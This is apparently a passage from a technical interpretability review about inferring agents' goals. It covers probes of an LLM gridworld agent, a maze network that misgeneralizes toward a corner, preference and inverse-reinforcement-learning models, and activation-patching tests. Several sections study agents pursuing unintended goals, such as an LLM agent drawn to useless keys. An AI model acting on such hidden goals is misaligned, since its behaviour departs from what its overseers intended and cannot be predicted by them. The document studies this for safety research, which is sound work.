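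A more basic difficulty is that the true grid predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does, with an average of 86.9% against 82.5%. If the model acted on the decoded map, one would expect the opposite. From the rates that Arghal and colleagues report, one can calculate how often a move was optimal on only one of the two maps. On 7×7 grids, about 1.3% of all moves were optimal only on the decoded map and 8.6% only on the true grid. On 15×15 grids, each figure was about 13%. So when the two maps disagree about a move, the decoded map predicts the model's behaviour less well on small grids and equally well on large ones. The most likely reason is that the probe makes mistakes that the model does not.

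The team's explanation is that choosing a single square for the agent and one for the goal discards the uncertainty in the map. They therefore repeated the analysis with the 3, 5 or 10 most probable squares for each. The model's moves were then optimal more often than on the true grid, except in empty grids, where every move was already optimal. But this test is also easier to pass. If one candidate goal lies to the left of the agent and another to the right, moving left and moving right both count as optimal, and with 10 candidates for each position, most moves may count. The higher scores would support the team's explanation only if the increase were larger than the easier test alone would produce.

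### What a shuffled map would score

A control for this would be to score the model's moves on the decoded map of a different grid with the same size and wall density. Such a map looks plausible but contains no information about the model's own grid, so its score would be the baseline. Arghal and colleagues do not report this control, and their released analysis pipeline has no step for it. They did release the decoded maps, so someone else could run it.

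Without the experiment, one can only estimate the result. In an empty grid, a shuffled map should match a little under half of the agent's moves, because two of the four directions are usually optimal. In a maze without loops, only one direction is optimal at each square, so the map should match about a quarter. Both estimates assume that the agent moves in all four directions about equally often. If the start and the goal tended to lie in the same corners, a shuffled map would often give the right direction, and the agreement expected by chance would be higher.

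On these estimates, the decoded maps contain information. A score of 94.6% in empty grids is far above 50%, and 65.8% in the densest mazes is far above 25%. The evidence is weaker for the errors, because the decoded map accounts for 37.4% of them in the densest mazes, which isn't far above what a map of the wrong maze might achieve.

The claim about errors needs a stricter control, since a decoded map is mostly a blurred copy of the true one. A researcher could take the true grid, move the agent and the goal by a square or two in random directions, and delete some of the walls at random. Some of the model's errors would look optimal on that map too, since a step into a wall can become a good move once the wall is gone. If randomly damaged maps accounted for half of the errors, the decoded map's 57.9% would be weak evidence that the model misperceives the grid. Arghal and colleagues' interpretation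 would look much stronger if the random maps accounted for only a fifth.

### A useless key on an equally good route

Even a perfect map would not show every goal, such as the model's attraction to useless keys. In Arghal and colleagues' grids with a locked door, where the key was necessary, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The team suspects that the model has learned from its training data to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and doesn't always suppress this association when the prompt gives it a different goal.

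When two equally short routes led to the goal, the model usually took the one past the useless key. In these grids, 76.0% of its moves were optimal, compared with 74.3% in matching grids without a key, though it reached the goal slightly less often (71.4% of runs instead of 75.5%). So the key attracted the model without lowering its agreement with the prediction "heads for the goal square", which if anything rose slightly.

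This happens because every move along either route counts as correct. The agent can pursue something else when it chooses between equally good moves, without changing its score. A researcher who suspects a second goal should therefore record which of these moves the agent takes and compare them with its moves in matching grids that lack the suspected object. The squares the model visited with and without the key overlapped by only 65.6% on average, although some of that difference presumably comes from randomness in the model's choices.

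### Reading the plan instead of the map

A map predicts actions only through a search algorithm, which may not plan the way the agent does. Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next 10 moves directly from its activations. They trained it on 3,000 runs and tested it on 300 others.

A powerful enough decoder could predict the agent's moves by solving the grid itself. To make this harder, the researchers had it predict all 10 moves at once, so that it couldn't use its first predictions to work out plausible later ones. They also compared decoders of different sizes. If the decoders were solving the grid, the largest should have done best, but the one with two layers generally beat the one with four.

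The two-layer decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations at the end of the model's reasoning, and 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning. For longer sequences of moves, the activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions. From these, the decoder predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of runs, compared with 0.1% for uniform guessing. The share of correctly labelled squares in the decoded map also fell from 75% to 60% during reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model begins with a broad picture of the grid and a rough plan, and that by the end of its reasoning it mostly represents the next step.

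These scores are not comparable with the 82.5% for the decoded map. The plan decoder's prediction counts as correct only if it matches the exact move the model made, whereas the map's counts as correct whenever the model's move was one of the optimal ones. Uniform guessing is also easy to beat, since a decoder that had learned only which moves are most common, or that models rarely turn straight back, would do so.

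### Readable but not controlling

Agreement between a decoded map and the model's moves does not show that the model uses the map. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. They kept the pairs in which the two grids shared no optimal move and the model chose correctly in both. Then they replaced some of the activations for one grid with those from the other, a form of resampling usually called activation patching. If those activations controlled the choice, the model should have made a move that was optimal in the other grid.

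Replacing the activations in a single layer (patching) did not change the model's choice in any of 456 runs. These runs covered three layers and four places in the text, including those where the probes had decoded the map. Replacing the activations in all layers at once did change the choice. In a control where the same move was right for both grids, the model kept to that move in all 144 runs, so patching did not simply disrupt the model.

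The researchers infer that the information is spread over many layers. A probe needs only one copy of the goal's position, but an edit may have to change all of them. The unedited layers still carried the original grid, and the model could also attend to the prompt. The result shows that the agent's moves can agree closely with a map decoded from layer 15 even if editing that layer alone does not change them. It does not show that the model ignores the activations that the probes read.

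*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, found a similar mismatch in the same model, which they studied in a single 9×9 grid with a key and a locked door. Using a method close to the one MacDermott and colleagues had proposed, the researchers fitted a value for each state as a weighted sum of the model's activations there. They then predicted that the model would make the move leading to the state with the highest value. In states they hadn't used for fitting, this predicted 45.2% of the moves the model made after reasoning. It predicted 29.2% of the moves the model made when it had to answer without reasoning, which is barely better than guessing among the four possible moves.

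The activations predicted the optimal move much better than the model's own move. In a separate experiment in a grid with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to the planner's optimal moves instead of the model's own, and its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. Part of this gap may come from ties, since a planner that always chooses between equally good moves in the same way is easier to predict than a model that varies. But the gap could also arise if the model represented the solution and did not always act on it. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered, when asked separately, that this direction was blocked.

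Okcu and colleagues also account for uncertainty in the decoded map by weighting every possible state by its decoded probability and calculating the expected value of each move. This is better than counting several candidate squares as equally good. The "belief-action gap" is the expected value of the best move minus that of the move the model made. This gap shrank from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, so the model's moves became more consistent with the decoded map even though the decoded position became less accurate. The absolute size of the gap should be interpreted cautiously, because the researchers had fitted the values to the model's own moves.

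Okcu and colleagues had little success controlling the model by editing its activations. They edited activations over up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, from which a probe could estimate fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations of one layer over these tokens produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases at best. Changing the written reasoning was far more effective. When they combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made for the prompt.

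## Predicting choices in situations not seen before

Held-out prediction is a stricter test than fitting known choices because it scores an explanation only on choices that had no influence on it. A researcher who has watched the mouse in 100 mazes can always match all 100 choices by listing them, but the list doesn't predict the choice in the next maze. Real explanations are rarely that bad. Still, whenever researchers choose features or adjust numbers to fit a set of choices, part of the agreement comes from accidents of that set.

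Predicting an agent's choices is a stricter test when the situations are newer. The easiest version is to predict what a previously observed agent will do in new mazes of the same kind. It is harder to predict how the agent will choose between two objects when nobody has seen it choose between them before. Predicting the choices of an agent that nobody has observed, using only a description of its training, is harder still.

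### New mazes

Mini and colleagues tried the easiest version. For each of the 5,239 mazes in which the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the corner, they recorded whether it reached the cheese and measured 11 properties of the maze, nearly all of them distances. They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of such measurements into a probability:

P(reaches the cheese) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + *c*₃*x*₃)))

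The main version uses three features. *x*₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, *x*₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and *x*₃ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The team fitted the coefficients on a random 80% of the mazes, predicted the outcome in the other 20%, and repeated this with ten different splits. All three coefficients were negative, so the mouse is more likely to reach cheese that is close to the corner or to the decision square.

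The predictions were right in 82.4% of the held-out mazes, and always guessing "cheese" would be right in 71.4%. With that guess as the floor and 100% as the ceiling, the completeness score is

(82.4 − 71.4) / (100 − 71.4) = 11.0 / 28.6 ≈ 38%

So predicting from three distances avoids a little over a third of the mistakes made by always guessing the same outcome. Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that the maze influences which goal the network pursues, rather than the choice being purely random.

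The test is slightly easier than it looks, because the team picked the three features after analysing the same mazes. This can hardly have raised the accuracy much, since there were so few features and so many mazes. The team also reports that its conclusions held in a second set of 10,000 mazes.

Accuracy can also miss a feature's influence. The distance from the decision square to the corner may influence the mouse even though, on its own, it predicted no better than the constant guess. If a feature lowers the chance of reaching the cheese from 80% to 60%, the best guess is still that the mouse reaches it, so accuracy doesn't improve. Scoring the predicted probabilities would reveal such an effect.

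### How predictable the mouse could be

The 38% is calculated as if a perfect explanation would be right every time. But the mouse draws its moves at random, and Mini and colleagues ran it only once in each maze. In a maze where the mouse would reach the cheese in 70% of runs, even someone who knew the network completely would be wrong about a single run 30% of the time.

If the mouse reaches the cheese with probability *p* in a given maze, the best guess is right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). The average of this probability over all the mazes is the ceiling, often called a noise ceiling. The ceiling is below 100% unless the outcome is certain in every maze, so the true score is probably higher than 38%. One run per maze isn't enough to calculate the ceiling, because a single result doesn't show whether the outcome was certain or random.

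Even two runs per maze would put bounds on the ceiling. If *a* is the share of mazes in which both runs end the same way, the ceiling must lie between *a* and ½(1 + √(2*a* − 1)). If the runs agreed in 90% of mazes, for example, the ceiling would be between 90% and 94.7%, and the completeness score between 47% and 59%.

With more runs, one could estimate the ceiling by finding the more frequent outcome in each maze and counting how often it occurs. Using the same runs for both steps makes the estimate too high. In a maze where the two outcomes are equally likely, the more frequent one in ten runs accounts for 62% of them on average. One can avoid this by using half of the runs to find the more frequent outcome and the other half to count how often it occurs.

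The network outputs the probability of each move at the decision square, so sampling is not needed to estimate it. The regression, however, predicts whether the mouse reaches the cheese. After turning towards the cheese, the mouse may still go astray, and it has more opportunities to do so on a long path. Some of the apparent effect of distance could therefore come from mistakes along the way rather than from the choice between goals.

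### A dispute about distances

The two distances from the decision square to the cheese are highly correlated (0.886). When features are this closely related, a regression can shift weight from one to the other with little loss of accuracy, and even the signs of the coefficients may be misleading. A reader of an early online write-up raised this objection, and the team responded with a series of checks.

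The researchers started with the six features that each beat the constant guess on their own, refitted the regression on 2,000 random splits, and kept the three features whose signs reportedly never changed. This is hard to reconcile with the published coefficients for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which are +0.523 in the regression on all six features and −0.516 in the regression on three. Unless the table is missing a minus sign, the direction of this effect depends on which other features are included.

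Removing only the distance from the cheese to the corner lowers accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%. Removing only the number of steps lowers it to 81.9%, and removing only the straight-line distance from the decision square lowers it to 81.7%. Each test set held about 1,050 mazes, so these last two drops amount to roughly five and seven mazes. In the second set of mazes, removing the straight-line distance from the decision square did not lower accuracy.

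The evidence that the number of steps to the cheese affects the mouse's choice is stronger. When the researchers edited a maze to lengthen the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse became far less likely to turn towards it. They also repeated the regression for 13 networks trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes, using about 550 mazes for each network. The number of steps and the distance from the cheese to the corner had negative coefficients every time. The coefficient of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was negative for nine networks, zero for three and positive for one.

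The dispute matters because an agent that simply prefers earlier rewards should respond to how many steps away the cheese is, but not to how close it looks. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the goal of reaching it. This may be true, but visual closeness is the feature with the weakest support.

Another reader asked why the distance from the cheese to the corner should matter, since convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere in the image. The team then plotted how often the mouse found the cheese at each position relative to the corner. The success rate clearly fell with distance, but a weighted sum would not capture the pattern well. A more flexible formula using the same measurements would therefore probably be more than 82.4% accurate.

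### New pairs of objects

Brown and Young gave their maze agents, which had learned to reach either one coloured shape or two in a row, a harder test. Four colours and six shapes give 24 objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, and 276 possible pairs. The researchers ran each of 298 agents 100 times on every pair and recorded which object it reached first.

If an agent has stable preferences, 24 numbers should be enough to summarise all these results. Brown and Young give each object a score and assume that the agent prefers A to B with probability

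P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

It is a strong assumption that an agent's choices depend only on a score for each option. Under this assumption, an agent that chooses A over B with odds of 3 to 1 and B over C with odds of 2 to 1 must choose A over C with odds of 6 to 1. No set of scores fits an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

For each agent, the researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would prefer in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Training did not require this consistency, since the agents were only rewarded for reaching one particular object at a time.

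The figure excludes near-ties, where the agent preferred one object by less than 10 percentage points. Excluding them makes the test easier, but it also removes the pairs whose apparent winner was most likely to be due to chance. With these pairs removed and 100 runs for each remaining pair, the noise ceiling should be much closer to 100% than in the regression for the mouse.

The test also requires less detailed predictions. Each of the 100 runs took place in a different maze, so the scores predict which object an agent reaches more often across mazes, not which one it reaches in a particular maze. An agent that usually went to the nearer object could still get a high score if it also slightly preferred crosses. The pairs are new, but each object also appears in about 17 of the pairs used for fitting.

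### New training histories

Brown and Young's most ambitious model, latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's preferences without observing the agent. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list *w* of ten numbers and simulates how training would change *w*.

In this model, the value of an object is

*v* = *φ* · *Sw*

Here *φ* is a list of ten zeros and ones that marks the object's colour and shape. The matrix *S* describes how quickly agents learn to value each feature and how far learning to value one feature affects others. When an agent meets objects *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that it reaches *a* first is

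P(*a*) = exp(*v*ₐ) / (exp(*v*ₐ) + exp(*v*_b) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object, which has a fixed value of 0.

To simulate training on a goal, the model repeatedly adjusts *w* to make reaching the goal more likely. A second term, with weight *τ*, rewards uncertainty and so keeps the probability below 1. If the maze contains no other objects, the adjustments move the goal's value towards 1/*τ*. For an agent trained in two stages, the second simulation starts from the values the first produced. The model has 57 adjustable numbers (55 in *S*, plus *τ* and a starting value), which Brown and Young fitted once for all agents.

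Geometrically, *w* is a point in a ten-dimensional space. The points at which the goal has the value 1/*τ* form a flat surface, and training moves *w* to the nearest point on that surface. Training on a second goal then moves *w* to the nearest point on another surface. Because each move is as short as possible, much of the effect of earlier training remains.

Features an agent already values can limit how much it learns to value new ones. Suppose, as a simplification, that all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect each other, all values start at 0, and training stops when the goal is worth 2. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the agent then trains on a red diamond, the object is already worth 1 because it is red. Training splits the missing 1 equally, so red rises to 1.5 and diamond only to 0.5, while cross stays at 1. The agent now values the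 old red cross at 2.5 and the new red diamond at 2. If the second goal had been a black diamond, diamond would have risen to 1.

Agents' lasting preference for the first goal is consistent with this account. In Brown and Young's real agents, a feature shared by both goals also became stronger, and a new feature gained less value when the goal's other feature was already familiar. According to the fitted *S*, crosses are the easiest feature to learn and black, the colour of the walls, is the hardest. With the fitted values and a start from zero, an agent trained on a red cross should choose a blue cross over a red diamond about 62% of the time, if it reaches either.

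The researchers compared the model with simpler or altered versions to find out which parts matter. The table gives the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), between the observed shares *p* and the predicted shares *q*. Lower is better, and 0 is a perfect match. Distractors are objects that were present during training but earned no reward.

| Model | Tested on held-out training histories | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
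|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Gives combinations of features their own values | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The middle column is the most demanding test, because the model has to predict the effect of a second stage without having seen one. The full model, the model that ignores order and the model that uses only the last stage are identical for agents with a single stage, so the large differences between them on two-stage agents come from how they treat the training history. Using only the last stage clearly makes the predictions worse. The order of the stages matters less, and on held-out histories the difference between 0.153 and 0.155 is smaller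 than the margin of error.

Brown and Young also calculated the best fit any score-based model could achieve, by fitting a separate value for every object and every agent. The resulting divergence on the full data is 0.092, compared with 0.151 for their own model and 0.368 for equal probabilities. With equal probabilities as the baseline, their model's completeness is 79%. With the model that uses only the last stage as the baseline (0.204), it is 47%. Both figures come from the data the model was fitted to, but its divergence is hardly higher on held-out histories, so completeness there should be similar.

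The full model correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 87.7% of clear cases, including those from agents used to fit it. Excluding runs in which the agent reached neither object lowers this to 79.0%, probably because many pairs that the agent mostly ignored then count as clear cases.

All these agents had the same architecture and learning algorithm, and only one was trained per history. Brown and Young also knew in advance that colour and shape were the relevant features. If the objects had less distinct features, researchers would first have to work out which features the values belong to.

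### What goal features would have to add

None of these predictions uses the network's activations. Mini and colleagues' regression uses measurements of the maze, the object scores use earlier choices, and the latent policy gradients use the training history. Brown and Young's ten "latent variables" exist only in the simulation, not in the network. The results show that the agents' preferences are fairly regular, and an explanation based on goal features should predict choices better than these methods do.

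For the mouse, one could add the activity of the 11 cheese channels to the three distances and predict its choices in the same held-out mazes. If accuracy rose well above 82.4%, the channels would contain information relevant to the choice that the distances lack. Eleven random channels from the same layer should serve as a control, because extra inputs from the network might improve predictions regardless of what they represent.

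The activations should also come from well before the choice. At the decision square, the "go up" and "go right" channels described in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* would predict the choice very well, but mostly because the network has almost finished choosing its move. Predicting the choice from activations at the starting square, many steps earlier, would be more informative.

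Even if a goal feature clearly improved predictions, a sufficiently flexible model that saw only the image could in principle predict the mouse equally well. The network has no memory, so its channels can't contain anything about the maze that isn't in the image. The advantage of a goal feature would be that it predicts well with very few numbers, and that researchers can check whether the network uses it.

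For Brown and Young's agents, one could measure how strongly a feature responds to each object alone and use this to predict which of two objects an agent will choose. This method would require no data on the agent's earlier choices. It would be most useful for an agent whose training history is unknown.

Nobody appears to have published either comparison. Researchers have used activations to predict moves in unseen situations, as with the Sokoban probes and Okcu and colleagues' fitted values. But those experiments didn't show whether a good model based on behaviour alone would predict the moves better.

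### Different goals, same behaviour

Even perfect predictions would not identify the agent's goal if another goal predicted the same choices. Researchers have studied this problem under the name of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000 and described exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result, a policy *π* is optimal for the rewards *R* if and only if, for every action *a*,

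(*P*_π − *P*ₐ)(*I* − *γP*_π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

*R* lists the reward for each state, *P*_π and *P*ₐ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action *a*, *I* is the identity matrix, and *γ* discounts later rewards. The term (*I* − *γP*_π)⁻¹*R* is the total discounted reward from each state if the agent follows its policy. The condition holds when the agent could never do better by taking another action once and then returning to its policy.

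Many reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal. *R* = 0 always does, because every action is then equally good. Amin and Singh distinguish harmless ambiguity from ambiguity that affects predictions in new environments. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount everywhere, is harmless because it doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. But two reward functions can also fit the behaviour in one environment equally well and lead to different behaviour in another.

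Their example is a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square *x*. It may be that only *x* is rewarding, or that another square, *y*, gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever this adds no steps. Both explanations fit every move. The agent's moves in a maze with different walls reveal that *y* is rewarding too, and its moves in another show that it prefers *y* when *y* is at most four steps away and *x* is at least 11 steps away. The useless key that attracted Arghal and colleagues' language model is a similar, real case.

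Some ambiguity remains even when the rewards look quite different. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a transformation called potential shaping, which gives every state a number Φ and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

If Φ is higher near the cheese, the mouse gets a bonus for approaching it and a penalty for moving away. Over a whole path, the bonuses and penalties cancel except for a term that depends on where the mouse starts, so every policy keeps its rank. An agent rewarded in this way for getting closer to the cheese therefore behaves exactly like one rewarded only for reaching it.

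An observer must also assume something about how goals produce actions. Observers usually assume that the agent behaves optimally, or that it makes random mistakes but makes them less often when they would lose it more reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse which errors in this assumption lead the observer to infer the wrong reward function. If the mouse takes a wrong turn by accident, an observer who assumes it never makes mistakes will think the dead end was a goal. Learning the goal and the pattern of mistakes together doesn't solve this. Skalse and Abate cite earlier theorems showing that a preference for simple explanations always allows degenerate answers.

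An agent's choices also depend on what it believes, so its goals alone may not be enough to predict them. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent chooses the best action according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the results of the agent's actions in training. They ask which actions an observer can rule out in a new environment.

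Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments, which work for 40% and 60% of patients in training. Doctors want to use it for patients whose blood pressure another drug has altered. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on everything observed so far. In one, the treatments will work for 20% and 80% of the new patients, and in the other, for 80% and 40%. The system's past behaviour can't show which model it has, so nobody can predict which treatment it will choose.

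Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible models. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule out any action if the new environment may differ from the old ones in unknown ways. The same is true if the agent has learned a substitute goal and the observer knows nothing about how it relates to the reward. The mouse's situation is similar, except that the observer knows the cheese and the corner were always near each other in training.

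### Mazes that separate the candidates

The remedy is to choose environments in which the remaining explanations predict different actions. Amin and Singh show how an experimenter with complete control over where each action leads could do this. The experimenter would first offer the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst, and then compare every other state with gambles between those two. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, about 20 experiments would be enough.

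Walls can't provide that much control, so Amin and Singh also propose choosing each maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, whatever the agent does. In their simulations, where the highest reward was 10, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even for the best estimate from a single maze. Their guarantees assume that the agent behaves optimally, so a mouse that moves partly at random would need to run each maze repeatedly.

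For the mouse, several explanations of its trips to the corner are still open. It always starts at the bottom left, so the top-right corner is also the region farthest from the start. These changes would help to separate them:

| Change to the maze | Explanations it separates |
|---|---|
| Start the mouse near the top right | Going to the corner, or getting far away from the start |
| Make the route to the corner begin with "left" or "down" | Heading for a place, or a habit of moving up and right |
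| Lengthen the path to the cheese without moving it | An effect of steps, or an effect of visual closeness |
| Replace the cheese with another yellow object | Seeking cheese, or seeking anything yellow |

A researcher should write down what each explanation predicts before testing the agent. Otherwise, the researcher can too easily explain every surprising choice by adding another goal afterwards.

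## Replacing or removing the goal features

To find out whether an agent uses its goal features, a researcher has to change them and see whether the agent acts differently. If the maze network's 11 cheese channels carry only the cheese's location, replacing their activations with those from another maze where the cheese is in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior. If the cheese is somewhere else in the other maze, the mouse should act as if the cheese were there.

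### From an explanation to a list of swaps

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a general method for designing such tests. Any explanation of a network implies that some of its activations can be swapped for those from other inputs without changing its behaviour. The method makes as many of these swaps as possible and checks whether the behaviour changes.

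The researcher first draws the network as a graph of computations and the explanation as a simpler graph, and states which parts correspond. The test then works backwards from the network's output:

1. Pick an input, such as a maze.
2. For each part of the network that the explanation says matters, work out the value it should represent, such as "the cheese is in column 4, row 9".
3. Pick another input at random for which this value is the same, and compute the part's activations from that input instead.
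4. Treat the parts that feed into it in the same way, as far back as the explanation goes.
5. Wherever the explanation says that a part doesn't matter, use its activations on a random input.
6. Measure how well the network still performs, averaged over many inputs.

A more specific explanation has more ways to fail. Redwood Research tested the method on a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced. A score of 100% meant the network performed as well as the intact one, and 0% meant it did as badly as when the correct answers were shuffled. Two partial explanations scored 88% and 84%, and a more detailed one that combined them scored 72%. For a second network, which had learned to continue repeated sequences of text, the team's initial explanation scored only 35%. The score rose to 86% when the team allowed information to flow along more routes.

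These percentages are hard to interpret. Some months later, one of the method's developers wrote that they no longer knew whether a low score meant an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor gaps.

### Same cheese, different maze

Mini and colleagues used a simple version of this method. They replaced the activations of the 11 cheese channels and left the other 117 channels in the layer alone. The replacements came either from mazes with the cheese in the same place or from mazes with the cheese elsewhere. They did this in two experiments:

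| Measure | Channels replaced | Same cheese location | Other cheese location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top action changed at the decision square (200 mazes) | 11 cheese channels | 11% | 40% |
| Average change in action probabilities (30 mazes) | 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Average change in action probabilities (30 mazes) | 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The first experiment is good evidence that the mouse's choice depends on the cheese location encoded in these channels. Moving the cheese made the swap almost four times as likely to change the top action, and a gap that large across 200 mazes is very unlikely to be due to chance.

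But the swap did change the mouse's top action 11% of the time. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, their activations would be identical in any two mazes with the cheese in the same place, and the swap would never change the top action. The channels must therefore also carry something else that affects the mouse, perhaps the position of nearby walls. Mini and colleagues also conclude that other factors have a weak influence through these channels.

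The 11% doesn't measure how strong this influence is, because a tiny disturbance can change the top action when the mouse goes right with probability 0.41 and up with probability 0.40. It would help to know how often swapping 11 random channels changes the top action at decision squares, but the team reports that control only for the second experiment.

Even a result of 0% would not prove that the channels represent the cheese's location. They could instead represent its distance from the top-right corner of the image, which is also the same in any two mazes with the cheese in the same place. The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together, which Redwood Research lists as a limitation. This matters here because the distance helps to predict whether the mouse will go for the cheese.

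The 40% figure also needs careful interpretation. Even a mouse that always sought the cheese wouldn't change direction every time, because the paths to the old and new locations may begin with the same step. The actual mouse also ignores the cheese in many mazes. The 117 unedited channels may still encode the cheese's real location.

Swapping activations can also change the agent's action without producing the one the explanation predicts. In Mini and colleagues' examples, the mouse went to the top right when the swapped-in activations came from a maze with cheese there, but it usually also went there when they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right. One would expect this from a mouse that often ignores distant cheese, but it could also happen if the swap merely erased the signal for the real cheese.

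A stricter test would include only swaps for which the explanation predicts a new move and count how often the mouse makes that move. Some researchers already test explanations of other networks this way. They change a value in the explanation and the matching activations in the network, then check whether both give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind this approach.

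### Why the averages look weaker

The second experiment covered every free square, not just the decision square. For each of 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues computed the action probabilities with the mouse on each square. They then replaced the activations of the 11 channels, recomputed the probabilities and averaged the total variation distance between the two sets. They repeated this with 11 channels chosen at random from the rest of the layer.

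As expected, swapping the random channels changed the probabilities by about the same amount wherever the cheese was, so these channels don't seem to carry much information about it. The location mattered for the cheese channels, but much less than in the first experiment. Keeping the cheese in the same place reduced the average change by only 30%, from 1.26% to 0.88%. At decision squares, it reduced the number of changed actions by almost three quarters.

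Forced moves explain much of this. In a maze without loops, moving the cheese changes the next step toward it only from squares on the path between the old location and the new one. If 30 of a maze's 300 free squares are on that path, even a mouse that cared only about cheese would have no reason to change its move on the other 270.

These squares lower both averages, so they can't by themselves explain why the averages are so close together. The swaps must also cause small changes unrelated to the cheese's location. Suppose a maze has 200 free squares and any swap shifts the probabilities by 0.9 percentage points on each of them. A swap with the cheese elsewhere also shifts them by another 80 points at the decision square. The average change is then 0.9 percentage points with the cheese in the same place and 1.3 with the cheese elsewhere. These invented figures are close to the real ones,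 although only the swap with the cheese elsewhere changes where the mouse goes.

The two experiments are therefore compatible, and the first is more informative about which goal the mouse pursues. Confirming this explanation would require looking at the changes square by square. If the extra change from moving the cheese were spread evenly over the maze, the explanation would be wrong.

How the team chose the replacements may have reduced the difference further. According to the published procedure, they generated a separate maze for each channel. When the cheese location was random, the 11 channels could therefore indicate 11 different places, and their effects may have partly cancelled out. Taking all 11 replacements from the same maze would avoid this.

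Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are somewhat weaker than one would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. They attribute this to possible bias in how they selected the channels. Such bias could explain why a swap with the cheese in the same place had more effect for the cheese channels (0.88%) than for the random ones (0.60%). But it can't explain why the swap had any effect at all, because replacing a channel's activations with identical ones changes nothing, however strongly the channel influences the mouse.

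One could test whether selection matters by choosing the channels again without looking at the mouse's actions. A program could score all 128 channels by how closely their strongest activation follows the cheese, and select every channel above a threshold set in advance. If the change with the cheese in the same place then fell to about 0.60%, selection would be the likely reason for the excess.

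A different test could identify what else the channels represent by taking replacements only from mazes that have the cheese in the same place *and* the same walls around it. If the top action then almost never changed, the channels would probably represent the cheese together with its surroundings. If it still changed in 11% of cases, the extra information would have to be something else, such as the mouse's position. This test is easier to run on mazes than on ordinary text, because a program can generate as many matching mazes as needed. Redwood Research found that in text there is sometimes no second example with the required properties.

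### Removing the Sokoban agent's stored route

Researchers can also remove information about a goal instead of replacing it. If an agent can no longer do something without a feature, that feature was necessary for the behaviour, at least in the network as it stood.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Sokoban agent in *Interpreting learned search*, another version of their study of path channels. The agent's memory lets it build a route in its 59 path channels over many moves.

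The researchers removed this memory but let the channels keep working. At each move, they ran the network on the previous observation, starting with an empty memory, and put the resulting activations into the chosen channels. These channels could then contain a route worked out during the previous move, but nothing older.

| Channels that lost their stored state | Drop in solve rate | Levels still solved (calculated) |
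|---|---|---|
| None | | 76.6% |
| 37 other channels | 10.5% | about 69% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% | about 45% |
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% | about 32% |

The drops are relative to the original solve rate, not in percentage points. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as percentage drops "compared to the original network", and elsewhere they report a drop of 100% for edits after which the agent solved no levels. The intact network solves only 76.6% of these medium-difficulty levels, so it could not have dropped by 100 percentage points. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), who trained the network, report that solve rate in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. The 57.6% drop therefore leaves the agent solving about 32% of levels, instead of the 19% it would solve if the drop were in percentage points.

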